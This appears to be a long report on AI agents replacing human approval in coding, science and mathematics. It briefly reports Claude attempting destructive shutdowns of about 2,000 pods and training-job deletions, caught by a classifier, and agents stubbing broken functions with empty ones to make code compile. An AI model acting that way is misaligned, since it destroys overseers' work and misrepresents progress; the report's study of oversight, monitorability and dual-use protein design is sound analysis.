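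On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic said it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Programmers had pushed for fewer interruptions in Claude Code, and the company then extended the change to its general assistant. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

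People still exercise judgement in this process. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Adobe, an Anthropic customer, lets agents build and check its pricing pages by themselves but has engineers review the finished pull requests. The speed of the change fits Gwern's prediction that companies will remove people who slow the machine down, but the checks that replaced them are closer to the monitoring and built-in limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

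The new checks have prevented damage. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

### A million lines and one supervisor

Two projects in 2026 tested how much work by AI agents one person could supervise. The first was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has 22 million downloads a month. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig and was tired of bugs caused by mishandled memory. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December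 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

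None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these among themselves and fixed them, then kept working until Bun's existing test suite passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux alone the suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked on compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team got some sleep.

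The finished change added just over a million lines of code. Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to finish them in 11 days. He read a lot of the code alongside the original, but mostly he supervised the process that produced it. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he had Claude change their instructions.

For example, several agents ran commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Others, assigned to make the program compile, replaced the broken functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging the new version, he checked that the tests were running and that none were skipped.

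This supervision caught many problems but not all of them. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which have since been fixed. In one case, a line of Rust looked the same as the Zig original, and the version programmers use for testing worked. But the line was missing from the version users receive, along with a function the program needed.

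The second project was GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs Copilot's agents. The result is 800,000 lines long, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite cost about $120,000 in AI usage and took three weeks of Toub's own time, and that he thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Bun's port cost about $165,000 at list prices.

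GitHub replaced one component at a time while continuing to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. This gave people many more chances to notice a problem than Bun's single merge did, but each pull request still averaged over 6,000 lines of new code. GitHub's publicity credited "one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) describes this as true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's colleagues built parts of the project and reviewed the work. It adds that no human read all 800,000 lines.

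Neither project had a human in the loop in the strict sense, because nobody approved each action. In both, people wrote or agreed on the specification, watched the results and decided when to accept them. That can give people real control, but only if something other than a supervisor reading the results can detect errors. Gergely thinks a company needs an expert who knows the program well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend money without knowing how well the work will go.

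Rewrites are also an easy case for this kind of control, because the old program shows what the new one should do and the agents can compare the two. But an old program does many things that nobody wrote down. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving a blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a new framework by hand. He had to make sure that old web addresses still worked and that people could log in with their existing passwords.

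*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. It argues that suggesting a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line program in months is dangerously naive. Bun came surprisingly close to Microsoft's pace, so the objection no longer holds as a general claim about speed. It remains a good warning for a government department whose 40-year-old payments system has few tests and whose original programmers have retired.

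Both rewrites produced software that agents depend on. Copilot's command-line tool has run on the new Rust code since August, according to GitHub (2026). Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of the switch by searching his own copy for the version number. Agents now write much of the scaffold that lets agents act, and a mistake in that scaffold could affect the limits on agents as well as the quality of their work.

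### Trading and driving

Stock traders removed human approval a generation earlier in order to trade faster. Christopher Steiner's book *Automate This* (2012) tells how the trader Thomas Peterffy connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal in 1987 so that it could place its own orders. Nasdaq insisted that orders come through the keyboard, assuming that a person would type them and think about each one, so Peterffy's engineers built a machine with rubber fingers to do the typing.

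On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to install new code on one of the firm's eight trading servers. A signal meant for the new code activated a disused function on that server, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when customers' orders had been filled. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to those servers too.

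Knight still had people in charge of its systems, but it was losing about $10 million a minute, which left them little time to understand the fault. The software was simple and had almost no intelligence, so the loss was a failure of control over automatic action in general. The regulator fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have automatic limits that stop bad orders before they reach the market. The rule didn't require a person to approve each trade. A competitor bought Knight the year after the loss.

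Driving shows why a company may prefer to remove the human supervisor rather than rely on one who gets bored. Google tested a motorway driving system on its own employees around 2013 and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020.

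Tesla took the other route in 2015 with Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive. Uber also relied on human attention when it tested self-driving cars. In March 2018, one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the operator's inattention, as well as Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of operators. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is much the same job as Anthropic's testers had by their fiftieth prompt.

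Google Maps still gives directions to human drivers. In this case the advisory software did not become an agent, and a different product took over the driving in a limited number of cities.

### Chess engines lost their human partners and stayed narrow

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later helped start a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. For a while, a human and a computer together played better than either did alone. In 2005 two American amateurs using several engines won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were better at deciding when to trust which engine.

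This advantage disappeared as the engines improved. The Elo system, which rates chess players, gives the weaker player an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in rating and a win counts as one point. At a difference of 700 points, the weaker player should score less than two points in 100 games. The best engines are probably at least that far ahead of the best humans, although the two groups have separate rating lists, so the comparison is rough. A human who overrules an engine that much stronger will usually be making a mistake. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

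So human judgement stopped adding much to the quality of play, yet chess engines remained narrow. More computing power makes an engine such as Stockfish better at chess and at nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero came closest to breaking this pattern in 2017, when it mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single training method. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go.

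A system can therefore begin acting without a human and still remain narrow. Chess engines did so partly because a game gives them nothing to take over beyond the next move. Programming has no such limit, since code can move money, send messages or control a machine. Once a coding agent can run the code it writes, it can also do work that has little to do with programming.

Most chess players don't want an engine to play for them. They could connect Stockfish to an online account and win nearly every game, but chess websites ban this and it would defeat the purpose of playing. Players mainly use engines to see what they should have played.

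### Writing and translation

Grammarly began in 2009 as a program that checked English and offered corrections, which the writer could accept or reject. In August 2025 the company announced AI agents that predict a student's grade, find sources or guess how readers will react. Two months later it renamed itself Superhuman, after an email company it had bought, and launched an assistant that works across a user's other programs.

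Most of the August products are called agents but only give advice. When one estimates a grade, for example, the student still decides whether to rewrite the essay. Grammarly had become much broader but still left most actions to the writer. The later assistant is a larger step because it connects to programs such as email and calendars, where software can act for the user.

DeepL started in 2017 offering only machine translation. In September 2025 it announced DeepL Agent, which carries out office tasks by operating other software. The translator remains available and still returns a text for somebody to read. The company stopped being narrow by adding a second product, which customers who want only translations can ignore. General assistants that also translate gave DeepL an obvious reason to expand.

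### Products that still only advise

These histories are a biased sample. Most are well known because a person's role shrank dramatically or because something broke, and several of the coding accounts come from companies that sell agents. A firm that tried an agent, found it a nuisance and went back to its old software rarely writes about it. A fairer test would count how many of the advisory programs on sale in, say, 2015 now act for their users. The proportion might be small.

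Some programs have nothing to act on. A weather service can predict a storm but can't control it, and the people who use the forecast do thousands of different things with it. Other programs would need expensive equipment before they could act, which is why the navigation system in an ordinary car still gives directions to a human driver.

Law and liability keep people involved in other decisions, including those of doctors and airline pilots. American tax software works out what a person owes and fills in the form, but the taxpayer has to sign the return and is legally responsible for its contents. The law has kept this approval step in place for decades, but few people who sign have checked the arithmetic.

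## How general agents absorb specialised science models

In 2026, the developers of many protein prediction and design models used by biologists, along with companies such as Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA, connected those models to general-purpose agents. This usually didn't require changing the models' weights. The models still only gave answers, but the agents began acting on them.

### What an agent needs before it can call a model

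A general-purpose agent can describe protein folding. To run a folding program, however, it needs help choosing a model, formatting the request, setting the parameters and interpreting the result, as NVIDIA's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery* explains.

Developers help general agents use specialised science models by writing skills, which are folders built around a text file of instructions. The file describes what a model does, its required inputs and optional settings, what it returns and how it tends to fail. A connector is software that carries the agent's requests to the model and returns the results. If a biologist asks an agent whether two proteins could fit together, the agent can use the skill to prepare a request and the connector to send it to a suitable model.

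1. The agent looks through short descriptions of its skills, finds one for a folding model and opens the full instructions.
2. It downloads the two amino acid sequences and arranges them in the format the model requires.
3. It sends the request. The model runs on a company's server or the laboratory's own computer and returns a file of coordinates with confidence scores.
4. The agent interprets the scores with the help of the instructions. It then reports the structure, runs the model again with different settings or sends the structure to another model.

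A few pages of instructions, called skills, can make a large difference to an agent's performance. In internal tests, NVIDIA found that its skills raised the share of tasks an agent got right from 60% to 100%. The software company K-Dense tested Claude Code on ten of NVIDIA's models and found that weaker language models gained the most from skills. The strongest language model failed mainly on a folding model with an unusual web address. Both companies benefit from good results, but the failures are easy to believe. Lack of documentation had been the main obstacle to these agents using specialised models.

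Sometimes an agent can use a specialised model's predictions without running the model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Database* skill downloads structures that AlphaFold has already predicted, then analyses their confidence scores. Agents could keep using those predictions even if Google DeepMind switched AlphaFold off.

### From custom code to a one-line command

Researchers worked out the basic technique for letting language models use outside tools in 2022 and 2023. ReAct, from Princeton and Google, had a language model alternate between reasoning in text and taking an action such as a Wikipedia search, with each result informing the next step. Meta's Toolformer learned to insert calls to other programs into its own text, including calls to a translation model, so a general model was already using a narrow one. In June 2023 OpenAI let programmers describe their own functions to its models,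 which could then reply with a properly formatted request to run one.

Each connection still took custom work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that early scaffolds gave detailed instructions to one agent, and that these often didn't transfer to other agents or even to later versions of the same model. If every pairing needs its own code, connecting 10 agents to 60 databases takes 600 pieces of software. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections, so each agent and each database needs only one adapter, or 70 in all.

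The protocol carried requests but didn't supply the know-how of an experienced user. Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 to fill that gap, and other companies adopted the format. A laboratory can now write down how it likes to run an analysis and share the file. NVIDIA provides a one-line command that adds a skill for a specialised model to Claude Code, and the user can then ask for a result in plain English. *AI Agent Skills*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, offers 66 scientific workflows that install the same way and work with many agents.

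### The products of 2026

Google announced Gemini for Science in May 2026. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, predict that general agents, rather than specialised models, will bring the next great advances in research. Yet Google is building its general agents on top of its narrow models. Its new skills give agents access to predictions from AlphaFold, which the announcement credits with helping more than 3 million researchers, and to AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

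Co-Scientist, another part of Gemini for Science, proposes hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a supervisor agent divides a research goal among other agents that suggest ideas, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and improve the winners. Google DeepMind is testing AlphaFold as one of Co-Scientist's tools in selected research collaborations.

Anthropic launched Claude Science six weeks later. Its coordinating agent can use more than 60 skills and connectors, start further agents and run large computing jobs (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). The app uses the same general model, Claude, that Anthropic's other customers use.

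| Product | What chooses the next step | Specialised models or data it can use |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit | Any agent the customer prefers | OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 for structures, Evo 2 for genomes, and others |
| Claude Science | A coordinating agent running on Claude | NVIDIA's toolkit, over 60 databases and the laboratory's own models |
| Google's Science Skills | A general agent, for example in Google Antigravity | AlphaFold's stored predictions, AlphaGenome and over 30 databases and tools in all |
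| Co-Scientist | Gemini agents under a supervisor agent | Scientific databases and, in some collaborations, AlphaFold |
| Boltz's interface | A person, or an agent such as Claude Code or Codex | Boltz's models for designing proteins and finding drug candidates |

Developers of narrow models have good reasons to help general agents absorb them. An agent may call a narrow model thousands of times, so a developer can gain business by making its model easy for agents to use. Boltz, which makes the Boltz-2 structure predictor, said of its new interface, "We built this for agents as much as for people." Buntz (2026), in *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*, reports that the company's own scientists had already been using its models through coding agents for months. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run such models, says more than 50 companies use its toolkit.

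### One protein, with and without its relatives

NVIDIA published a worked example in Claude Science that predicts the shape of a fungal protein, Seh1, first alone and then with a proposed partner. Seh1 folds into a propeller shape with a gap, and structures from other organisms suggest that the partner fills it.

The agent downloaded both protein sequences, 384 and 976 amino acids long, and built alignments, which compare each protein with its relatives in other species. Where changes in one protein tend to accompany changes in the other, the two may touch. The agent then ran two folding models, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, first with the alignments and later without them. Each model returned an interface confidence, a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how reliable the predicted contact between the proteins is.

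| Model | Interface confidence with alignments | Without alignments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Boltz-2 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The weights stayed the same and the scores barely varied across five samples, so the difference came entirely from the choice of input. A person made that choice here, by specifying the alignments in the prompts and telling the agent to stop if it couldn't make one rather than quietly substitute another kind. With a vaguer request, the agent would have to choose, and a user who saw only a score of 0.14 might wrongly conclude that the proteins don't fit together.

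Interpreting the scores takes similar care. OpenFold3 gave Seh1 alone an overall confidence of 0.25, against 0.87 for the pair, even though other scores showed that it had folded the single protein well. The overall score depends heavily on the interface between proteins, which a single protein lacks. An agent that didn't know this might discard a good structure.

Both models placed the same part of the partner protein in Seh1's gap. NVIDIA calls this a compelling hypothesis rather than proof, since no laboratory has confirmed that the two proteins bind. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were trained largely on the same public archive of measured structures and used the same alignments here.

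### Designing proteins from start to finish

Anthropic gave Claude far more freedom in a test where it designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how people chose 16 targets, wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words and set a budget of $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14 at once. Claude then worked for 24 or 48 hours.

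Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach and installed open-source models from their public repositories. Some of these models proposed shapes, others found amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and others predicted whether the results would bind. Claude revised the most promising candidates and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs tested against the other 15 targets, 354 bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

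Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares the hit rates of 22% to 35% with the 10% to 15% typical of such campaigns. The comparison is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the target, and Claude's ranged from 0% to 90%. But one of the laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, published its own account of the result, so the evidence for the successes isn't limited to Anthropic's report or a computer's predictions.

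Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude succeeded by coordinating specialised models that protein designers already use every day, not by suddenly learning protein physics. Horsman also thinks the prompt may be the most interesting part of the release, because it sets out how an expert runs a design campaign. About a third of it concerns science and tools. The rest covers matters such as pacing the budget, delegating work and checking results, and Anthropic's team revised those parts until Claude could reliably keep going for two days. Claude did the planning, which the structure predictors couldn't have done, but its structure predictions would have been worse without them.

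### What people still decide

In the binder campaign, people still decided which targets to pursue and whether to order the designs. They also approved some of Claude's requests while it worked, such as requests to access a website or run code. But Shanehsazzadeh writes that these approvals "carried no scientific content", and the laboratories made every design exactly as Claude delivered it. People could have stopped the campaign at many points, but their approvals had no influence on the biology.

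Approving costs can have the same weakness. Buntz asked Claude Code to screen eight compounds against a cancer target using Boltz's interface. The agent estimated a price of 20 cents and waited for confirmation. The bill came to about 10 cents because Boltz's recommended filters had discarded several of the most drug-like compounds before the model scored them. Buntz had approved the price without learning about the filtering, which shaped the result. A request for approval is more useful if it also shows which candidates the agent is about to exclude.

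Records help people find such mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Science* explains that the app saves the code, software environment and conversation behind every result, while a separate reviewer agent flags wrong citations and numbers it can't trace. An institution's administrators can also control which connectors, skills and remote computers the app may use. These restrictions work in advance, whereas a record helps only if somebody reads it. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to produce about 10 literature reviews, many of them over 100 pages. One such review could previously take his team two years. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and the team is now working with human experts to improve those agents. An epidemiology group at the University of California, San Francisco, independently validated the results it got from the app, which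 is a much stronger check but takes more human time.

Overseeing the agents themselves may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening.

Scientists still usually choose which experiments to run. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, that a researcher with 100 possible experiments and money for 10 could ask an agent to help pick them. The researcher can refuse the advice, but may find that hard to justify once it has led to a few good results. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's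 drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are far too few to show which chooser is better, but the result could still make a laboratory director more willing to follow an agent's advice.

Automated laboratories can remove this decision as well. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks to find ways to make proteins more cheaply. It worked in a closed loop, using the results of one batch to design the next without a scientist choosing in between. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes Aviv Regev, head of research at Genentech, as saying the drug company is building infrastructure for autonomous, closed-loop discovery.

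Experts told NTI that most automated laboratories can still run only particular workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher can handle. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, agrees that they suit only some fields and cost a lot to build. Cells also take time to grow, however quickly an agent proposes the next test. These limits give scientists time to think, but they also make laboratory work the slowest part of research, so companies have a strong reason to automate it. The experts expect that within two to five years, systems will design molecules, test them and retrain the underlying models in a continuous cycle, which would change the narrow model's weights too.

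### When narrow parts make a general whole

Some developers hope to build safe systems out of narrow components, as Keep The Future Human proposes. This can work if whatever connects the components is also limited. For example, a laboratory could run the Seh1 test with a fixed script that downloads two sequences, builds the alignments, calls both models and stops. The script could not use the models for anything else.

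A general agent is different because it can decide what to do with each answer. Consider a model that predicts how well a protein will bind to a target. Let f(s) be its score for the amino acid sequence s. The model calculates f(s) for whatever sequence it receives and has no preference for high scores. An agent can change the sequence slightly, ask for a new score and keep the change if the score goes up. After many repetitions it approaches

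s\* = argmax f(s)

which is the sequence with the highest predicted score. The agent has turned a predictor into a designer without changing a single weight. Claude's binder campaign used cycles of this kind, in which it redesigned candidates and ran the predictions again.

The goal comes from the agent's search, so a safety test of the predictor alone would miss it. The search can also exploit the predictor's mistakes by selecting sequences that score highly because the predictor is wrong about them. Claude combined the scores of three predictors to reduce this problem, but most of its designs still failed to bind.

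Testing every combination isn't practical either. An agent that makes five calls in a row, each to any of 10 models, has 100,000 possible sequences. Most would fail because one model's output won't work as the next model's input, but a tester would have to find the ones that work. An agent that can write code also isn't limited to those 10 models. Nobody had installed design or prediction tools for Claude before the binder campaigns, so it built them itself during the first hour.

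The limits that did hold in those campaigns applied to the whole system and did not depend on how narrow the protein models were. Claude had a fixed budget, a deadline, a cap on the number of programs it could run in the cloud, and a list of websites it could reach.

The agent is also a sensible place to check the user's purpose. A folding model receives a sequence but no information about why somebody wants the structure, while the agent usually receives the whole request. Biology that helps researchers develop medicines can also help people who want to cause harm, so Google DeepMind gave Co-Scientist classifiers that flag unethical research goals. In August 2026 Anthropic was still keeping protein design out of the generally available version of its Claude Fable 5 model. These measures cover only the companies' own agents, and a toolkit that works with any agent will also work with one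 without such checks.

### What the developer of a narrow model can control

Developers have the most control if they keep the weights and run the model on their own servers. Google DeepMind requires AlphaGenome users to have a key, a password that identifies who is calling the model. A developer that issues keys can refuse a customer, limit the number of calls or cut off an account. It can also log the calls, and thousands of requests for slight variations on one sequence would suggest a search is under way. The developer still wouldn't know what the customer does with the answers.

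Developers lose most of this control if they let customers run the model themselves. NVIDIA recommends starting with its hosted service and moving a model to a local computer when an agent will call it repeatedly, because local calls are faster. This advice is sensible, but it means that the long automated searches a developer would most want to log are the most likely to run where the developer can't log them.

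A licence can forbid some uses of a model even after the developer has released the weights, but the restriction has little effect when a good substitute is free. Anthropic's team excluded AlphaFold 3's weights from the binder campaigns for licence reasons. This made little difference to what Claude could do, because the prompt let Claude run AlphaFold 3's published code with weights from OpenFold3. The team had also tested predictors on 3,532 earlier designs, using a measure that reaches 1 when every real binder ranks above every failure. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 and a combination of three open models scored 0.66, although the AlphaFold 3 score came from fewer runs.

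Some people still can't afford the computing for large searches, but the price is falling. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that one of the company's general-purpose research models took just under four weeks to rewrite the code that runs more than 30 open-source biology models. The biology models now run about four times as fast on average, and Anthropic is giving the new code away. A laboratory that would have spent its whole $10,000 budget for one target on running such models could now do the same search for about $2,500.

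## Where general models replace specialised ones, and where they do not

A protein model that an agent calls thousands of times is still useful, but in mathematics, general-purpose models learned to do the specialised systems' work themselves. Nobody altered those systems or connected them to an agent, but the important work moved to models that can do far more than mathematics, so the old systems' limits no longer restricted the AI doing that work.

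### Two specialised systems at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's problems.

AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated each contest problem into Lean. A neural network then suggested a step, Lean computed what was left to prove, and a search program followed the most promising branches. Google DeepMind trained the network much as it had trained AlphaZero to play chess, by rewarding it for finished proofs. Few suitable problems existed in Lean, so a version of Gemini, Google's general model, turned about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million in Lean. When a contest problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated variations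 on it, trained on those and tried again.

AlphaGeometry combined a rule-based program with a language model. The rule-based program applied fixed rules to a diagram and derived everything that followed, such as equal angles and equal lengths. If this didn't reach the answer, the language model suggested adding a point or a line, and the rule-based program ran again. AlphaGeometry 2, the version Google DeepMind used in July, had a faster rule-based program and a language model based on Gemini.

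Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translated version. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

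### General models reach gold

A year later OpenAI scored 35 points, enough for gold, with what it describes as a general-purpose reasoning model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other programs. Three former medallists marked its answers. Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who contrasts the model with Go or poker systems that took researchers years to build and did little else.

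Google DeepMind also scored 35, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its answers. It used Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general model, so the company that built AlphaProof had a general replacement for it within a year. Gemini read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit, whereas AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days.

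These models were general, but their developers had prepared them for the contest. OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American that they had made a "mad dash" to get a model ready in time. Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. Specialised systems had kept up, since the start-up Harmonic produced Lean proofs for five of the same six problems. The general models' scores were no better, so at this point a laboratory would have chosen one for its convenience and other abilities.

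### The proofs of 2026

General models then solved problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and attributed the proof to a new general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August and reported results from an internal version of Astra, the model that game developers later used to fix their code.

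In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, this time with an enormous scaffold. According to the account Willison quotes, agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They found the solution after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it, so a general model was now doing the work that Google DeepMind had built AlphaProof to do.

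The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came on October 6. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and the value of either one fixes the value of the other. Under the conjecture, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where at least 1 − ε of the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles where at most ε of them can, which almost certainly means no fast method exists. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

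OpenAI released the proof with hundreds of others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports 372 results, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports 706. The counts probably differ because many results fill several papers. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

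OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes all of them to an "internal frontier model". It doesn't call the model general-purpose, as the May announcement did, but the model very probably was. OpenAI says that it is working to release the model and that it evaluates such models on other sciences too, which would be odd for a program that could only prove theorems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis puts them. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

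This was a mixed system, with a human expert working alongside Claude. In a statement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge writes that he chose two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That doubt is reasonable for this proof, but OpenAI's single-prompt results make it risky to generalise.

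| Result | Model | What surrounded it | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 28 points (2024) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean, a geometry program and human translators | Specialised, with help from Gemini |
| Olympiad, 35 points (2025) | OpenAI's reasoning model | Nothing but the text of the problems | General |
| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | Internal OpenAI model | A large group of agents, then Lean | Probably general, in a large scaffold |
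| Unique Games (October 2026) | Internal OpenAI model | An agent, then Lean | Probably general |
| Riemann (November 2026) | Claude | A mathematician for months, and Lean | Mixed |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a different kind of mixed system. A general language model writes programs, a separate program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36.

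The general models are much broader than the specialised systems they replaced, but not always more agentic. The olympiad model of 2025 read a problem and returned text, so it was as much a tool as AlphaProof. The Navier–Stokes agents, however, worked for days and divided a task among themselves. A mathematician who wants only proofs may now get them from a model that can also run a business's computers. Whether the model runs them depends entirely on its scaffold.

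### What happened to the proof checker

General models replaced the programs that find proofs but not the program that checks them. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could read that many pages in a reasonable time, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof after a single day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

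The volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiled. They used two independent tools to make sure the code proved this statement rather than a similar one. Then they ran the proof through several checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. They ran the checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. By contrast, mathematicians are still working through a 900-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI.

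A proof checker is a narrow program that nobody has a reason to broaden, because its value comes from being small, separate from the model it checks and unable to do anything else. It lets people keep control over which proofs they accept, but not over much more. Aaronson wrote the day after OpenAI's October release that almost no human had understood any of its proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) adds that some results don't have Lean versions and could contain errors, so people still need to read the arguments for those.

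### A language model in a robot's body

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. It reports in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model used mainly for text and code, though with so few episodes its true success rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

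The same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running the company's robot models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The two figures come from different tasks, one simulated and one real, so they don't measure how far ahead the purpose-built model is. They do suggest why a factory would buy one, since engineers can design a packing station to handle one failure in 25 but would struggle with two in five.

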